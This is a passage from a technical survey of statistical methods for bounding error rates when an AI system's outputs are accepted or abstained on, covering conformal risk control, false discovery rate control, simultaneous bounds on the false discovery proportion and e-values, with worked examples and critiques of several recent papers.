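For such an operator with about a thousand labels, a list of 20 thresholds fixed in advance is a better way to get these bounds than DKW. Each threshold gets a Clopper–Pearson bound at failure probability δ/20. At the threshold that accepts 300 verdicts, the bound is 9.6%, which meets the 10% target and is about one point looser than the better outcome of the split. The operator can consult all 20 bounds as often as they like.

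## Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration samples

The tests and bounds above leave a wide margin below the target, so that only a small fraction of possible calibration samples lead to a threshold whose errors exceed it. An operator who needs the errors to meet the target only on average over calibration samples can leave a much smaller margin. The standard method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues published in 2024. Its margin is equivalent to adding one item with the worst possible loss to the calibration sample.

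### The rule and its proof

Suppose each item has a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and that the strictest threshold gives every item a loss of at most α. Write Lᵢ(t) for the loss of item i at threshold t. With n calibration items, the rule is

t̂ = the lowest t for which (L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee is that a new item's expected loss at t̂ is at most α, where the expectation covers both the calibration sample and the new item. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the proof, which comes down to four steps:

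1. Imagine that the new item's label were known, and let t* be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 items is at most α.
2. The order of the items doesn't affect t*, and the new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at t* is therefore at most α.
3. At t̂, the calibration losses plus 1 come to at most α(n + 1). The new item's loss is at most 1, so t̂ also meets the condition in step 1, and t̂ can't be below t*.
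4. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the new item loses no more at t̂ than at t*.

Only the last step uses monotonicity. For a monotone loss, the method is only slightly stricter than requiring the calibration sample itself to meet the target. Suppose the operator in the running example wants at most 2% of all verdicts to be both wrong and accepted. With 1,000 labels, 2% is 20 wrong acceptances, and the rule permits 19. A binomial test of one fixed threshold at δ = 5% would permit only 12.

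A limit of this kind doesn't control the FDR, though. If 2% of all verdicts are wrong acceptances and the system accepts only 10% of verdicts, the FDR is 20%.

### The FDR as an average loss

The linear score from the first section turns the FDR target into a limit on an average. With "wrong" and "accepted" equal to 1 or 0 for each item, the limit is

E[(wrong − α) × accepted] ≤ 0,

and if the expectation also covers the calibration sample that set the threshold, this is the average guarantee.

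Adding α to the score puts it between 0 and 1, as conformal risk control requires. With a 10% target, the loss is then 1 for a wrong acceptance, 0 for a right acceptance and 0.1 for a rejection, and the average loss must be at most 0.1. Raising the threshold past a wrong verdict lowers its loss from 1 to 0.1, but raising it past a right verdict increases its loss from 0 to 0.1, so step 4 of the proof fails.

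Nguyen and colleagues make a loss monotone by replacing each item's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This is useless for this score because a correct verdict would keep its rejection loss of 0.1 even after acceptance, so correct verdicts could never offset a wrong one.

### The counterexample

The 2024 paper already contained an example in which the guarantee fails for a non-monotone loss, and Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out how the failure depends on the sample size. There are m bad settings and one safe one. At each bad setting an item has a loss of 1 with probability p, which is above the target, and a loss of 0 otherwise, independently of its losses at the other settings. At the safe setting the loss is always 0. The rule goes through the bad settings first and stops at any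 that passes. If each passes with probability q, the expected loss is

p × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With 200 calibration items, a target of 10% and p = 12%, a bad setting passes if its losses total at most 19, which happens in 16% of samples. The expected loss is 10.0% with ten bad settings and 11.7% with 20, and it approaches 12% as the number of bad settings grows.

The violation can in principle be much larger, but only with an enormous list of settings. With 20 calibration items and p = 50%, a bad setting passes in about one of every 50,000 calibration samples, so it takes roughly 200,000 independent settings to bring the expected loss to 49%. Thresholds on a single score accept overlapping sets of items, so they have far fewer independent chances to pass by luck. The example disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show how badly the rule does on an ordinary score.

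### How far the threshold moves when one item is removed

Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability. Take all n + 1 items, calibration and new. For each one, compute the threshold from the other n and record the left-out item's loss there. Because the items are exchangeable, the average of these n + 1 losses has the same expectation as the new item's loss at t̂. Now compare it with the average loss at a single reference threshold computed from all n + 1 items. If the expected difference is at most β, then

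expected loss at t̂ ≤ expected loss at the reference threshold + β.

It follows that if the expected loss at the reference threshold is at most α − β, the expected loss under the rule is at most α, which proves the theorem. For a monotone loss, β is zero and the theorem reduces to the original guarantee.

For a classifier that accepts or abstains, Angelopoulos studies the uncorrected rule. For targets below 50%, the bound is

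β = 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one item drops out. With 1,000 items, a 10% target and an average K of 5, β is 0.9 percentage points. That is an excess in the linear score, and to turn it into an excess in the FDR one has to divide by the share of items accepted. At 30% acceptance it becomes 3 points, for an FDR of at most 13%. The corollary as printed adds β directly to the error rate, which seems to leave out this division.

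A good ranking keeps K small. If verdicts near the threshold are wrong far more than 10% of the time, the running error share crosses the target steeply, and removing one item shifts the crossing by only a few places. Angelopoulos also bounds the average K by the expected number of positions where the running error share is in a thin band just above the target.

This second bound appears to hold only when the share of errors among accepted verdicts crosses the target once. Suppose the target is 10%, a threshold that accepts 400 verdicts with 40 errors passes, another that accepts 150 also passes, and every threshold in between fails. Removing one correct verdict leaves 40 errors among 399, just over 10%, so the threshold moves back about 250 places. The proof counts the positions that change from passing to failing, and there may be few of those even when the threshold moves far. The bound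 is therefore least reliable for scores with confident errors, where the lack of monotonicity does the most harm.

In the ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos calibrated on 1,000 images with an accuracy target of 90% and repeated the procedure on 100 resamplings. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% under the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% when the target error was lowered by β. Learn then Test, at δ = 10%, was much more conservative, and its thresholds varied more.

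The second experiment used a model that marks polyps in medical images, calibrated on 500 images. The loss was the share of marked pixels that lie outside the polyp, computed for each image and then averaged, so it is the per-output kind of FDR. β was about 0.00007, and the correction made no visible difference. An image's share changes gradually as the threshold moves, whereas an accept-or-abstain loss jumps. For gradual losses, Angelopoulos proves that the excess is at most L/(c(n + 1)), where L is the maximum rate at which any one item's loss can change and c is the slope of the average loss where it crosses the target. The bound also requires that the average loss does not come close to the target anywhere else.

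In both experiments, Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration items with replacement, measuring the leave-one-out difference in each resample and taking the mean. No theorem shows that this estimate is large enough, and Angelopoulos lists a proof as future work. The theorem also treats β and the corrected target as fixed numbers, but both depend on the data when β is estimated. The ImageNet result is good evidence that the uncorrected rule does little harm on average when the score ranks well, but the correction with an estimated β doesn't provide a finite-sample guarantee.

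### A price for the number of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues make no assumption about stability. They take a list of m thresholds fixed in advance, independent items and losses between 0 and 1, and prove that the rule with the extra item exceeds the target by at most

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

The last threshold on the list must have an expected loss of at most α. A threshold that rejects everything satisfies this because its loss is exactly α. The table shows D for 100 thresholds and its effect on the FDR if the system accepts 30% of items on average.

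| Calibration items | Excess in the linear score | Excess in the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 19 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

Doubling the list to 200 thresholds raises the first entry only to 6.1 points, so the number of labels matters much more than the length of the list. A bound of the same type from Angelopoulos is about 7.5 points for 1,000 items and a similar list.

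Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the rate can't be improved for this rule, because for some populations the excess is of the order of √(ln m / n). Their result covers losses in general, and the excess is probably smaller for overlapping thresholds on one score.

They suggest aiming at α − D to offset the excess. The proof then requires the last threshold to have an expected loss of at most α − D, and rejecting everything no longer meets that requirement. To control the FDR this way, an operator would already need to know a threshold that beats the target by at least D, but finding such a threshold is most of the purpose of calibration.

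Learn then Test gives a better average bound than this one. The threshold it certifies has probability at most δ of being bad, and even the worst threshold has an expected linear score of 1 − α. The average excess is therefore at most δ(1 − α), or 4.5 points at δ = 5% and 0.9 points at δ = 1%, regardless of the number of labels. So far, relaxing the guarantee to an average has brought no provable benefit, but it does let the system accept more items.

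### Searching from the safest threshold

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how far a new AI system may depart from an older one that its operator trusts. For this purpose, it extends conformal risk control to non-monotone losses by changing the direction of the search. The rule starts at the strictest threshold, moves towards looser ones and stops before the first failure, so the chosen threshold and every stricter one must pass. This resembles fixed-sequence testing but uses the average loss plus one extra item instead of a p-value. In the example with 150 and 400 accepted verdicts, the search would stop at or before 150 and not reach the dip at 400.

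Prinster and colleagues point out that the direction of search alone doesn't make the rule valid. They prove that the excess is at most Cε, where C is the maximum rate at which any item's loss can change with the threshold and ε measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration item replaces another. A right-or-wrong loss jumps at the item's own score, so no finite C exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

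With the linear score, the search must also start at a different threshold. Rejecting everything gives each item a score of exactly α, and the extra item pushes the average above α, so a search that starts by rejecting everything fails immediately. With a 10% target, the first threshold has to accept at least nine calibration items, all of them right. An operator would choose this starting threshold in advance, as in fixed-sequence testing.

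The paper's FDR experiment uses answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. The system deletes every claim whose confidence score is below a threshold. The loss is the fraction of an answer's remaining claims that are false. Over 25 random splits, the average FDR was at or below the target at every level tested. Recall, the share of true claims that survive, was at least as high as with Learn then Test or with a version that made each answer's loss monotone, and often much higher.

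This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't seem to cover it. The share of false claims in an answer jumps whenever a claim drops out, so this loss has no finite C either. An average over 25 splits also can't show how often a single calibration goes wrong.

### LEC and SCOPE

Two methods for language models state exact average control of the FDR, with no excess term. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, apply theirs to question answering. Badshah and colleagues use the same rule in *SCOPE*. The rule takes the loosest threshold at which the linear scores of the calibration items add up to −1 or less. This is the same as

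(wrong calibration items accepted + 1) / (calibration items accepted) ≤ α.

This rule is the uncorrected rule with one error added. At a 10% target, it allows 29 errors among 300 accepted verdicts, compared with 30 under the uncorrected rule and 21 under the exact binomial test.

The proof in the appendix of *LEC* relies on one equation, which sets the new item's expected score at t̂ equal to the expected average score of all n + 1 items at t̂. The calibration scores add up to at most −1 and the new item contributes less than 1, so the average is negative. *LEC* justifies the equation by exchangeability, citing the argument for conformal risk control. Badshah and colleagues add that t̂ doesn't depend on the order of the calibration items.

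That makes the n calibration items interchangeable with one another, but not with the new item, which wasn't used to choose t̂. If the new item changes places with a calibration item, the threshold changes, which is why Angelopoulos's theorem uses a separate threshold for each left-out item. The original proof avoids the problem by working at t*, which depends on all n + 1 items in the same way, and then uses monotonicity to get from t* to t̂. This last step isn't available for the FDR. The equation in *LEC* in effect assumes that the threshold performs as well on new items as on the sample used to choose it, so it assumes away the bias that calibration has to correct.

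The counterexample to Shrestha and Kim's claim also disproves this one. It uses an uninformative score, with 12% of items wrong at every score, and a 10% target. If the ten highest-scoring calibration items are all correct, their linear scores add up to −1 and a threshold passes. This happens in 28% of samples, and across 1,000 items the rule finds some passing threshold in about two thirds of samples. The pooled error rate is then 12%, above the 10% that the theorem states. The left side of the disputed equation is positive here and the right side is negative.

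The theorem has no exception for populations like this one, where no threshold can meet the target, and adding that exception wouldn't help much. If the top 0.1% of scores always belonged to right answers, some threshold would meet the target, but the pooled error rate would still be close to 12%.

A larger margin doesn't make the exact guarantee possible either, because a rule that keeps P(wrong | accepted) at or below 10% in every population can never accept anything. Suppose a rule sometimes accepts items in one population. Consider a second population with the same scores, in which every item is wrong with probability 12% regardless of its score. Any finite pattern of right and wrong labels can occur there too, so the rule will sometimes accept items, and 12% of those it accepts will be wrong. Learn then Test avoids this limit because its guarantee may fail with probability δ, and procedures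 that control the average FDP in batches avoid it because they count an empty batch as zero.

The linear rewriting in both papers is correct, and approximate control is plausible. Their rule differs from the one Angelopoulos analysed by a single error, so its excess over the target should also be small when the score ranks well and the sample is large. The measurements fit this expectation. Wang and colleagues averaged over 500 random splits, with about 5,000 calibration questions from CommonsenseQA and 4,000 from TriviaQA. At a 5% target, an average of 4.97% of one model's accepted answers on CommonsenseQA were wrong. At a 10% target, the average for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA was 9.87%, compared with 8.78% for a rule that uses Clopper–Pearson bounds. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 comparisons and report averages between 9.7% and 9.9% at a 10% target, for four judges on three benchmarks.

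The smaller margin lets the system accept more. The next table gives the share of all correct TriviaQA answers that each rule accepted.

| Model | Target | *LEC* | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 60% | 52% | 39% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 65% | 57% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 72% | 62% | none |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues call the confidence bounds overly conservative. A guarantee that holds only on average allows more acceptances because it gives up the protection against an unlucky calibration sample. Whether that is a good trade depends on the operator.

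*SCOPE* compares its method with a baseline that omits the extra error. On one benchmark, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the baseline had an average error rate of 12.4%, against 9.8% for the paper's method. Most of this gap probably comes from the baseline's different uncertainty score. The extra error would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the baseline's estimated error rate, because the baseline accepted about 57% of verdicts, or about 570 of the 1,000 calibration items.

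Wang and colleagues extend the rule to a pair of models, where the second answers questions the first is too uncertain about. They choose both thresholds together to control the error rate of the whole system. With a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20% of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 34%. Calibrating each model separately missed the system-level target. The proof for two models contains the same equation, and searching over pairs of thresholds means trying many more candidates, any of which could meet the target on the calibration sample by chance. An operator with a few hundred labels should therefore trust the two-model version less than the single-threshold version.

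### What an average leaves open

Even when the average guarantee holds, it weights each operator by how much their system accepts. If one operator accepts 40% of items with an FDR of 9%, and another accepts 4% with an FDR of 20%, the pooled rate is 10% and the guarantee holds, although the plain average of their two FDRs is 14.5%.

It also provides little information about a single calibration. The table shows three rules applied to a threshold that accepts 300 calibration items, with a target of 10%.

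| Rule | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true FDR is just above 10% | Chance of passing if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 30 | 55% | 16% |
| *LEC* and *SCOPE* | 29 | 47% | 12% |
| Exact binomial test | 21 | 5% | 0.3% |

The measured averages are 9.7% to 9.9%, so if the results of single splits are spread fairly evenly around such an average, nearly half of them are above 10%.

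The same gap appears in a test for memorization whose average guarantee is not in dispute. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model has memorized a passage or could simply have predicted it. They compare the probability that the model generates the passage with the probabilities for 5,000 control passages from Wikipedia entries dated after the model's training data ends. The test reports memorization only if the passage's probability exceeds a threshold set by the controls. The error rate is the false positive rate, the share of unseen passages whose probability exceeds the threshold. Unlike the FDR, it can only fall as the threshold rises.

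For a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. An unseen passage is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%, averaged over control samples. The rate varies from one set of controls to another, and follows a Beta(5, 4,996) distribution if the controls are independent draws and their scores near the threshold don't tie.

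Cooper and colleagues calculate from this distribution that the threshold keeps the true rate at or below the nominal rate for only 56% of control samples. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.18%, almost twice the nominal limit. If the threshold is the highest control score, with a nominal rate of 0.02%, it meets that rate for 63% of samples.

More controls bring the realised rate closer to the nominal one, but the chance of exceeding it stays near one half. With 500,000 controls and the same limit, the 95% bound falls to about 0.107%, and the threshold meets 0.1% in about 51% of samples. To hold 0.1% with 95% confidence using the original 5,000 controls, a tester would have to set the threshold at the second-highest control score instead of the fifth-highest. The average false positive rate would then be 0.04%, less than half the permitted rate.

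## Bounding the false discoveries in the batch actually processed

The memorization test ranks one passage among a set of controls. An operator can rank each item in an unlabelled batch among the calibration items in the same way, and can look at the batch's scores before deciding how many to accept. The relevant quantity is then the batch's false discovery proportion (FDP) rather than a threshold's error rate in the population.

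### Conformal p-values

Outlier detection is the simplest case. Suppose a filter should flag toxic comments, and the calibration sample consists of 999 clean ones. The conformal p-value of a new comment is

p = (calibration comments that look more toxic + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of the 999 clean calibration comments look more toxic than the new comment, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A clean comment is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it gets a p-value this low with probability 0.5%. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the comment isn't clean. The method needs no toxic examples for calibration.

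Jin and Candès adapted this idea to selecting items with a desired outcome, such as active molecules or correct verdicts. The calibration sample then contains both good and bad items, with labels. For right-or-wrong outcomes and the usual choice of score,

p = (wrong calibration items with a higher score + 1) / (n + 1).

In the running example, a new verdict that scores just high enough to join the top 300 has 15 wrong calibration verdicts above it, so p = 16/1,001, or 1.6%.

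The right items still count in the denominator, which makes this an unusual p-value. It doesn't limit how often a wrong item gets a low value. Instead, it limits how often an item is both wrong and has a low value:

P(wrong and p ≤ u) ≤ u.

To see why, we can suppose the new item's label is known and rank all n + 1 items, with the wrong ones first, ordered by score, and the right ones after them. The new item is equally likely to take any rank. If it is wrong, its rank divided by n + 1 equals its p-value.

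Song and colleagues replace the 1 in the numerator with a random number between 0 and 1. This spreads the p-values of clean items evenly over the whole interval, which is convenient for theory and changes little in practice.

### Benjamini–Hochberg on ten verdicts

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure turns the p-values of a batch into a selection. With m items and a target α, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the first k items. Here are the six best verdicts in a batch of ten, with 1,000 calibration items:

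| Place in the batch | Wrong calibration verdicts above it | p-value | Cutoff at α = 5% | Cutoff at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 32 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 37 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 57 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 90 | 9.1% | 3.0% | 6% |

If the other four p-values also miss their cutoffs, the procedure accepts two verdicts at 5% and four at 10%. At 10%, the third verdict misses its cutoff, but the procedure accepts it because the fourth meets its cutoff.

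The condition is the same as m × p / k ≤ α, where the left side estimates the FDP. Suppose a batch of 1,000 new verdicts contains 300 with p-values of at most 1.6%. About 16 wrong verdicts should have p-values that low, so the estimate is 16/300, or 5.3%. This resembles the rule in *LEC* and *SCOPE*, which also adds one error to the count, but here the number of acceptances comes from the new batch.

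Unlike that rule, this one has a finite-sample guarantee. If all items are independent draws and the operator fixes α beforehand, the average FDP is at most α, with empty batches counted as zero.

The guarantee is still an average over both calibration samples and batches. If every batch yielded four acceptances at α = 10%, the average number of errors per batch would be at most 0.4, but any batch with one error would have an FDP of 25%.

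### Raising α after seeing the result

Song and colleagues illustrate a common misuse with an example of 100 hypotheses. A scientist runs the procedure at α = 5%, finds two discoveries too few, and raises α to 10% to get more. The guarantee at 10% no longer applies, because it holds only if the scientist would have used 10% regardless of the data.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is nothing to find, so every discovery is false, and that the 100 p-values are independent. The procedure then makes at least one discovery in 5% of samples at α = 5% and in 10% at α = 10%. A scientist who moves to 10% after finding nothing at 5% therefore has an average FDP of 10%, twice the level they started with.

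If the scientist keeps raising α in steps of five percentage points until something passes, every sample ends with only false discoveries, so the FDP is always 100%. The final α is equally likely to be any multiple of 5% from 5% to 100%, and it averages 52.5%. One scientist in ten would report a level of 10% or less.

### Bounds for every selection

A scientist who wants to look first needs a bound on the FDP that holds for every selection they might make. Genovese and Wasserman (2004), in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control*, built one by considering which items might be the bad ones:

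1. Take every subset of the batch and test, at level δ, whether its p-values look like independent draws from a uniform distribution.
2. Keep the subsets that pass, since each could be the complete set of bad items.
3. At each threshold, compute the FDP that each remaining subset would imply, and take the largest.

The true set of bad items passes its test with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the bound holds at every threshold. Even a batch of 15 items has 32,768 subsets, but many tests have shortcuts that avoid checking them all.

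Genovese and Wasserman tried this method on 15 p-values from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. At α = 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes four discoveries. The 95% bound on the FDP of those four is 25%, or one error. Their test uses only the second-smallest p-value in each subset, so it can never rule out a single error, and the bounds for small selections are poor. The lowest bound at any threshold is 11.1%, or one error in nine. Another test could give quite different bounds.

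Goeman and Solari (2012), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, extended the idea from thresholds to arbitrary selections. The user can pick any set of items for any reason, and the method bounds the number of false discoveries in it. The method uses closed testing, which rejects the hypothesis that every item in a group is bad only if a test rejects that hypothesis for the group and for every larger group containing it. The bound is the size of the selection's largest subset for which closed testing does not reject this hypothesis.

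Suppose there are only two items, with independent p-values of 6% each. Neither is significant at 5%. But if both items were bad, the product of their p-values would be this small only 2.4% of the time, so a test based on the product rejects the hypothesis that both are bad. The user can select both items and state with 95% confidence that at most one is a false discovery, without knowing which.

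The bound is valid whenever the test doesn't reject the full set of bad items, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, closed testing can't reject any part of that set, including the bad items in the user's selection, so the bound is at least the number of those items. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) notes that the user can revise the selection as often as they like. *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) shows that Genovese and Wasserman's construction and closed testing give equal bounds.

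This freedom reduces power. According to *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), power is good for a few dozen hypotheses but falls as the number grows into the hundreds.

### A closed formula for nested selections

An operator who always accepts the items with the lowest p-values doesn't need a bound for every possible subset. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, derive simple formulas for such nested selections. If the p-values of the bad items are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k at once,

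false discoveries among the first k ≤ c × (1 + m × p₍ₖ₎), rounded down, with c = ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. At δ = 5%, c is 2.16. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have p-values of at most 0.5%. The expected number of false discoveries is at most 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate of the FDP is 5%. The bound is 2.16 × (1 + 5), which rounds down to 12 false discoveries, or 12%. The bound is always at least two false discoveries, so a selection needs at least 20 items to have a bound of 10% or lower.

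Katsevich and Ramdas also give a version for a method of selecting variables in regression, and apply it to genetic data on platelet counts. The original analysis targeted an average FDP of 10% and selected 1,460 regions of the genome. The FDP bound, which holds at every cutoff simultaneously with 95% confidence, reaches 10% at 813 regions. This list is much shorter, but the researcher can also see that the bound for the top 270 regions is 1.5%, and can choose between the two lists after examining them.

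The formula doesn't cover conformal p-values, because they all depend on the same calibration sample. If that sample happens to contain few suspicious-looking clean comments, every clean comment in the batch gets a p-value that is too low.

### Controlling the median

*Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2022) still lets the user change the target but lowers the confidence to 50%. Its method uses large p-values to estimate the number of false discoveries. The p-values of bad items are about as likely to fall below 0.2 as above 0.8, whereas good items rarely have p-values above 0.8. The number of p-values above 0.8 is therefore an upper bound, with 50% confidence, on the number of bad items with p-values below 0.2.

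In their example, 400 of 500 simulated p-values come from bad items. Of the 500, 180 are below 0.2 and 82 are above 0.8, so with 50% confidence at least 98 of the 180 are real discoveries. To cover all thresholds in a range, the method takes a family of nearly straight lines, fixed beforehand, and uses the lowest one that stays above the count of large p-values throughout the range. With one family, the user can accept 54 items at a target of 5%, then change the target to 1% and accept 44. With another, the user can accept 53 at 5% and none at 1%, so the choice of family matters a good deal for small selections.

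In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, at least one bound in the range failed in 27% to 50% of runs, depending on how the p-values were related. The method found slightly fewer real effects than Benjamini–Hochberg in most settings. For example, with independent p-values, medium-strength signals and a 5% target, it found 43% of the real effects, while Benjamini–Hochberg found 50%.

The method needs the p-values of the bad items to be roughly symmetric around one half. Randomised conformal p-values for outlier detection meet this condition, because reversing the order of all scores turns each p into 1 − p and leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The p-values for selecting correct verdicts do not meet it. For example, if 20% of calibration verdicts are wrong, these p-values can hardly exceed 0.2, so none lie above 0.8 and the method would report no false discoveries.

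A 50% guarantee may also be too weak for a single expensive batch, because the FDP can exceed the target in half of all batches, and by any amount.

### Simulating the p-values of bad items

Song and colleagues turn the dependence between conformal p-values into an advantage. With exchangeable items and no ties, the p-values of clean items depend only on ranks, and every ordering is equally likely. Their joint distribution is therefore known exactly for any n and m, whatever the model or the data. The operator can simulate it on a computer:

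1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1. Treat the first n as calibration scores and the rest as a batch, and compute the m conformal p-values.
2. For each t, compute F(t), the share of these p-values that are at most t. On average F(t) equals t.
3. Record the largest value of (F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t)) over a range of t, such as 0.01 to 0.99.
4. Repeat this B times, add one infinite value to the list, and take the 1 − δ quantile T.

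The envelope is G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)). Below the range it stays at G(0.01), and above the range it is 1. A new curve F stays under the envelope everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, even if B is small. The infinite value ensures this, much as an added item with the worst possible loss ensures the guarantee in conformal risk control. The probability is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(B + 1), so with 1,000 simulations it exceeds 1 − δ by less than 0.001.

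To bound the FDP, the operator multiplies the envelope by the size of the batch and divides by the number of items selected:

FDP(t) ≤ m × G(t) / (items with p ≤ t), for every t at once.

For outlier detection, the numerator bounds the number of clean items with p-values up to t. For selection, it bounds the number of wrong items with p-values up to t. The selection bound uses a ranking that puts all right items last. Each wrong item has the same p-value as in that ranking, and the whole ranking follows the simulated distribution. Song and colleagues believe this is the first finite-sample bound for conformal selection that holds at all thresholds.

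### What the bound gives in the running example

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration verdicts and a batch of 1,000 new ones, 300 of which have p-values of at most 1.6%. In the simulated distribution, about 16 p-values fall below 1.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The standard deviation would be 4.0 if the p-values were independent, but it is higher because they share a calibration sample. A larger batch doesn't remove this extra noise, because all its items rely on the same 1,000 calibration labels.

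| Bound with δ = 5% | False discoveries allowed among 300 | Bound on the FDP |
|---|---|---|
| One p-value cutoff, fixed in advance | 26 | 8.7% |
| All cutoffs, margin proportional to √(t(1 − t)) | about 33 | about 11% |
| All cutoffs, constant margin | about 70 | about 24% |

The last two rows use large-sample theory instead of simulation, and the true figure in the second row is probably a little higher because the counts at strict cutoffs are skewed. The shape of the envelope matters far more than whether the bound holds at one cutoff or at all of them. A constant margin is too wide at strict cutoffs, just as the DKW margin was for rare errors.

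An earlier bound by Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024) has a constant margin derived from a Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz-type inequality. Song and colleagues found that simulation gives a visibly smaller constant margin than this inequality does, and that scaling the margin by √(t(1 − t)) helps much more at small t. Restricting the range in step 3 also helps, since the scaled gap fluctuates a lot near 0 and 1. A statistic based on likelihood ratios was too conservative except below t = 0.1, although it looks attractive in theory.

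### Two refinements

The first refinement uses the fact that accepting five more items can add at most five false discoveries. Suppose the envelope gives a bound of five false discoveries for a strict cutoff that accepts 40 items, and 12 for a looser one that accepts 45. The second bound can be lowered to 5 + 5 = 10. The operator compares every pair of cutoffs this way and keeps the lowest bound for each cutoff.

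The second refinement applies to outlier detection. The basic bound treats the entire batch as clean, which overstates how many clean items could have low p-values. About half of clean items should have p-values above 0.5, so if only 350 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, there are probably about 700 clean items. The method finds the largest number of clean items compatible with the observed p-values at every t, allowing for the envelope, and then uses envelopes for batches no larger than that. This requires no extra failure probability, because the count is valid whenever the envelope is.

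Applying both refinements together takes time proportional to the square of the batch size. In the simulations, the combination always gave the tightest bound, and the second refinement helped more when the batch contained more outliers.

### Simulations and the DAVIS experiment

Song and colleagues first tested the outlier bound on artificial data with 50 features. They trained a detector on 1,000 clean points, calibrated it on another 1,000 and applied it to batches of 1,000 containing 10% outliers. With δ = 10%, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs. Coverage above 90% is unsurprising because the bound still has to allow for more clean items than the batch contains.

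The second experiment used DAVIS, a dataset of 30,060 drug-protein pairs with measured binding strengths. It used 20% of the pairs to train a small neural network, another 20% for calibration, and the remaining 60%, about 18,000 pairs, as the batch. The goal was to select pairs whose binding strength exceeds the 80th percentile for their protein target. Again with δ = 10%, the bound held at every cutoff in 92 of 100 runs, close to the nominal 90%. One would hope for this result because the score used here makes the count of wrong items exact at the strict cutoffs that matter. The plotted bounds are also lower than the bound with a constant margin.

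They then imitated the scientist who keeps raising α. Starting at 5%, they increased the level by five percentage points at a time until the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected at least 5% of the batch, or about 900 pairs. The final α underestimated the true FDP, while the simultaneous bound stayed above it. The paper lists as a limitation that the bound was rather loose at the chosen cutoff, because it has to hold at every cutoff the scientist could have chosen, including many unreasonable ones.

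### E-values and a path of selections

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, avoid some of this looseness by returning to an average guarantee that holds even if the target is chosen late. They replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. In the betting tests, the gambler's money, which starts at one unit, is an e-value.

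For conformal selection, each item gets a weight that grows with the model's confidence. Right calibration items get a weight close to zero. The e-value of a new item is

E = weight of the new item / average weight of the n calibration items and the new item.

If the new item is wrong, it has the same kind of weight as the wrong calibration items, and a large E means that it stands out from them. The method sorts the batch by e-value and attaches an estimated FDP to each possible selection:

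estimated FDP of the first k = m / (k × E₍ₖ₎), or 100% if that is smaller,

where E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value. Suppose there are 99 calibration items with a total weight of 20, and ten new items. The top five might look like this:

| Items accepted | Weight of the last one | Its e-value | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 17% |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 33 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 28% |
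| 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 82% |

The user can look at the whole table and choose any row. A laboratory that must fill three places would accept three items, with an estimate of 10%. Zhu and Simeone prove that, however the user chooses,

E[ true FDP / estimated FDP ] ≤ 1.

For the proof, write a for the estimated FDP of the chosen selection. Each accepted item has an e-value of at least m/(ak), so a wrong acceptance counts as one error and contributes at least m/(ak) to the sum of e-values. The number of errors is therefore at most ak/m times that sum. Dividing by k and by a gives

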